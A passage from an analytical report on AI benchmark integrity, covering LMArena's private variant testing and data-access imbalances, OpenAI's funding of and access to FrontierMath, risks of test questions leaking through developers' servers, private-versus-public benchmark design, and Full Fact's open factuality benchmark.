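In its first reply, LMArena stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison made a similar objection to this reply, since the rule lets a company hide its failed variants and the public loses useful information about how its other attempts performed.

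### Unequal access to Arena's data

Companies also learn from the site's prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of contests. No model from Reka, a small company, ever took part in more than 3.3%.

LMArena disputed a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and put the share of open models at 40.9%. The two figures cover different groups. Singh and colleagues give 8.9% for fully open-source models and 38.6% when models with only public weights are included, which is close to LMArena's number. By either count, two companies received about as much data as all the open models combined. LMArena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience.

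Singh and colleagues then tested whether training on Chatbot Arena data helps. They kept the total amount of training data fixed and varied the share that came from Chatbot Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Chatbot Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but gains on other tasks were limited. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard uses a judge model instead of human votes, so the experiment doesn't measure a gain on Chatbot Arena itself. The objection is fair, but the result still shows that training on a leaderboard's own prompts can raise a related score much more than general ability.

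### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The table compares them with Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the site's 2026 policy.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena gives private results only to the company, which may withdraw a variant during testing |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Companies may test several variants, with no stated number |
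| Remove open and proprietary models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Show models in a way that reduces uncertainty in the ranking | Mostly equal chances, with adjustments for users' experience |
| List every removed model | Adopted |

The last change addresses the finding that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in contests, although only 47 were officially listed as retired. According to its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena began recording all retirements publicly in June 2025.

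Since September 2025, LMArena has also marked a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released version (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2025). The current policy extends to models that join the leaderboard shortly before their general release. The model's developer must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and LMArena removes the model if they differ.

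These rules make another case like Llama 4 less likely and reduce the effect of luck. But the main incentive remains, because a company can still test many variants and keep the unsuccessful ones secret. The same could happen on a factuality test whose organiser privately scores unreleased models. A good rule would require the organiser to announce how many variants each company submitted, even if their individual scores remain private.

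### OpenAI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems with answers that software can check. Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024 and told the mathematicians who wrote the problems to keep them confidential and not to discuss them by email. Many of these mathematicians did not know that OpenAI was paying for the work and had access to most of the problems and solutions.

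Epoch AI first publicly acknowledged OpenAI's support on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced its o3 model with a reported score of about 25% on FrontierMath. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, then drew attention to the arrangement. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that the contract had barred the group from disclosing OpenAI's support until around the launch of o3, and that the group had made a mistake by not negotiating harder for openness.

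Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later gave the details. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI was free to test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

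Epoch AI was still finishing the set of 50 when it published this account, so nobody could have used it to check the o3 score at launch. Its lead mathematician personally believed the score was legitimate but said the group couldn't vouch for it until it had done its own evaluation.

According to Besiroglu, OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Commenters on the post noted that the company could still run the test repeatedly to decide which version of a model to develop. Reusing any test this way can inflate a score even if none of the problems enter the training data. There is no evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems or used them to choose between versions.

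A separate discrepancy concerned how the test was run. OpenAI's announcements gave two scores each for o3 and o3-mini, one of at most 10% and another of at least 25%. A member of Epoch AI reported in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* that o3-mini scored 11% in the group's own run. The higher figures could have come from extra computing power, tools or a vote among many attempts, none of which would involve a leak. Buyers would still have had no public way to get that performance.

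### What the held-out problems revealed

Epoch AI later published separate results for the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and for those Epoch AI held out. The figures in the table come from two Epoch AI publications, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Tier 4 contains FrontierMath's hardest problems.

| Model and problems | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where it did not |
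|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

Only the last row shows a gap in the direction a leak would produce, and that 10-point gap could easily be due to chance. OpenAI had the solutions to all but 53 of the 290 problems in Tiers 1–3, and with a sample that small, a gap would have to reach about 15 points to be statistically significant.

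On Tier 4, both models did better on the held-out problems, which suggests those problems were easier and could hide the effect of a leak. Epoch AI could correct for this by measuring the score gap between the held-out problems and the rest for a Google or Anthropic model, then subtracting it, since neither company had OpenAI's access to the solutions. These comparisons also predate a major correction of the test, so some of the "unsolved" problems may have had wrong reference answers.

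Epoch AI chose different terms for a later collection of unsolved mathematical problems. According to *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a grant from Schmidt Sciences supported the work. Epoch AI sells access to the programs that check solutions, but promises uniform terms for all buyers, with no exclusive access. This removes one company's advantage over its competitors, although any buyer can still use the programs to improve its models.

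Organisers accept such arrangements partly because they need money. One commenter on the LessWrong post estimated that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million. Epoch AI says it approached several potential funders before partnering with OpenAI. Factuality benchmarks can have similar conflicts of interest without outside payment. For example, Google both builds the FACTS suite and competes on it.

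### How a hidden question becomes exposed

Even an organiser with no ties to a developer has to send its questions to the developer's servers to test a commercial model. The servers may keep copies, and the questions can then reach a later model if the developer trains on its logs or an employee searches them for test material.

Truong and colleagues argue that AI tests need stricter protection than the SAT, the US college admissions test. A student sees the SAT questions once and will forget most of them, but a server can store every question exactly and indefinitely.

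A company that serves its own model on Chatbot Arena receives every prompt that users send to that model. When Singh and colleagues raised the number of Cohere variants on the site from one to three, the share of the site's prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

A factuality benchmark would be much easier to game than FrontierMath if it used the same arrangement, in which the model's developer sees the held-out questions but not the answers. The developer can look up most factual answers but may be unable to solve a research-level mathematics problem.

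### Private content and public design

To support their proposal of private content and public design, Truong and colleagues compare the SAT with several AI tests:

| Test | What the organiser hides | What it publishes | Main weakness or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Questions in current use | Specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades | The organiser can control human test-takers more easily than servers |
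| US face-recognition tests | Test images, often even after the evaluation | Methods, results and analyses of errors | Limited information about specific tasks |
| Scale AI's SEAL | Questions and scoring thresholds | General methods and categories | Outsiders can't reproduce the results, and Scale AI also sells training data |
| Stanford's HELM | Almost nothing | Questions, model outputs and scoring code | Developers can train on the questions |

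The face-recognition tests come closest to solving the exposure problem. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency with no product to sell, invites companies to submit their algorithms and tests them on data it keeps from the companies. An organiser can test open-weight language models the same way. A company with a closed model would have to place a copy on computers that neither side could secretly inspect or change, which is much harder than granting ordinary access.

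Scale AI's SEAL leaderboard uses expert-written questions and can exclude models that may have seen the prompts in earlier tests. But Scale AI also supplies training data to the companies whose models it ranks. Even if no question leaks, the training data it supplies may resemble its test questions and give its clients an advantage. Truong and colleagues describe this as a risk but don't present evidence that it has changed a ranking.

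HELM takes the opposite approach. It publishes details of 42 testing scenarios and seven kinds of measurement, so anyone can rerun the test or look for mistakes. But its medical version withholds some items to protect patients.

These cases illustrate the options, but they don't establish that keeping a test's content private and making its design public works best. Truong and colleagues rated the tests by judgement and did not compare how much scores were inflated under each arrangement. They also say Chatbot Arena releases all its prompts and votes, but Arena says it releases only a fraction.

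### What outsiders can't check

Truong and colleagues acknowledge that some people want to publish everything. These people argue that hidden questions make bias harder to detect and give an advantage to companies with privileged access, and that organisers should respond to leaks by adding new questions. Others want to hide almost everything, because they think models can memorise so much and an accurate score matters more than a reproducible result.

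FrontierMath provides strong evidence for the first group's worry. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that by June the review had found errors in 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted the test, and it had been in use for about a year and a half.

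Publishing the questions might have exposed many of those errors sooner, although few people could have checked such difficult problems. Factual questions are easier for outsiders to check. Haas and colleagues could correct SimpleQA's reference answers, and Turner could find the shortcuts in TruthfulQA, only because they could read the questions.

If 5% of a factuality test's reference answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 95% on accuracy and 90 on net score. It will also appear to hallucinate on the questions where the reference answer is wrong. Neither a company that disputes the result nor a buyer can prove the error without seeing the questions.

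Bias is even harder for outsiders to detect. An organiser may draw too many questions from one country or profession, or use phrasing that favours the model that wrote the questions. A published list of topics would reveal some of this bias, though not unfair wording or outdated answers. That is a good argument for the public design that Truong and colleagues recommend.

### Comparing the remedies

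No single safeguard deals with leaks, errors and conflicts of interest together.

| Remedy | What it helps prevent | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Independent operator | Developers choosing favourable settings or reporting only their best run | Developers still receive the questions |
| No-retention agreement | Questions reaching training data through logs | Outsiders can rarely check that the developer complied |
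| Single-use questions | Developers benefiting from questions they kept | High cost and harder comparisons between models |
| Published samples | Misunderstandings about format and difficulty | Errors and bias in the other questions |
| Outside audit | Errors and favouritism that the organiser missed or ignored | The auditor may have conflicts or leak the questions |
| Retirement followed by publication | Permanent secrecy about errors | Readers learn of errors only after relying on the scores |

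A company can easily agree not to keep the questions, and some already offer access without storing requests. The agreement should at least be in writing. One FrontierMath contributor doubted that even a written promise would reassure anyone, because outsiders couldn't verify it and developers often don't notice that they are training on a test. Another commenter replied that a binding agreement would increase the company's legal risk if an employee exposed a breach. Both points are reasonable, so an organiser should not rely on an agreement alone.

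Single-use questions require less trust but run out quickly. With a pool of 6,000 questions and 1,000 questions per test, an organiser could test six models from each developer before repeating a question. Some developers release enough models to use up the pool within a year, so it may be better to save fresh questions for suspected leaks.

Published sample questions help outsiders understand a test, but a small sample provides little evidence about the test's error rate. Epoch AI has published 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems. If an organiser picked 12 questions at random and outsiders found no errors in them, the error rate in the full test could still be as high as 22%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 60 questions, the limit falls to about 5%. If the organiser publishes its best questions instead, outsiders can't use them to estimate the error rate in the rest.

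An auditor can do the same check without publishing anything, by drawing 60 or more of the private questions at random and verifying the answers under a confidentiality agreement. For a factuality test this would take a few days, and it addresses the strongest objection to secrecy. The auditor should have no financial tie to any company in the ranking, and should be careful about using a commercial model for help, since this sends the questions to a developer again, perhaps along with their answers.

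Publishing retired questions suits organisers who already replace their questions regularly. Leaks of retired questions can't affect current scores, and publication lets outsiders check old results. Organisers can't reuse published questions as anchors between versions, so they should keep some private. NIST often keeps its test data secret even after an evaluation, which preserves the data for reuse but prevents outsiders from checking the results.

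A private factuality test probably works best with an independent operator, a written no-retention agreement, a random audit and eventual publication. Truong and colleagues argue that organisers who hide questions must also keep replacing them and limit how often each developer sees them.

### Full Fact's open benchmark

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has chosen to make its test open to inspection. Its *A benchmark for AI to build trust* describes a plan to ask leading models the same questions every day and publish the results in full. The charity says there is no independent, public-interest system for checking these AI services, and it wants to fill that gap.

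The first report, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, appeared in October 2026 and covers ten weeks of testing. The test used 22 questions, from simple facts to disputed civic topics such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. The charity's staff graded the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. An appendix gives the questions, the charity's own answers and the full analysis, so readers can check the reasoning behind the grades.

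Many of the chatbots' answers were accurate, and none repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated information as current, or described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. A closed-book test with fixed answers would miss these errors, and a single run would miss day-to-day changes.

The main limitation is the small number of questions. A chatbot that answered each question once a day for ten weeks would give 1,540 responses, but to only 22 questions. These are not a random sample of civic questions, and even if they were, a score of 80% would have a margin of error of about 17 points. The daily repetition measures consistency well but provides little information about how the chatbot would do on other questions.

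Publishing the questions also makes the test easy to game, since a developer could correct its model's answers to all 22 without improving anything else. Those corrections would at least help people who ask a chatbot what identification they need to vote, whereas similar corrections on SimpleQA would be almost useless to users, because few people need to know who won an obscure award.
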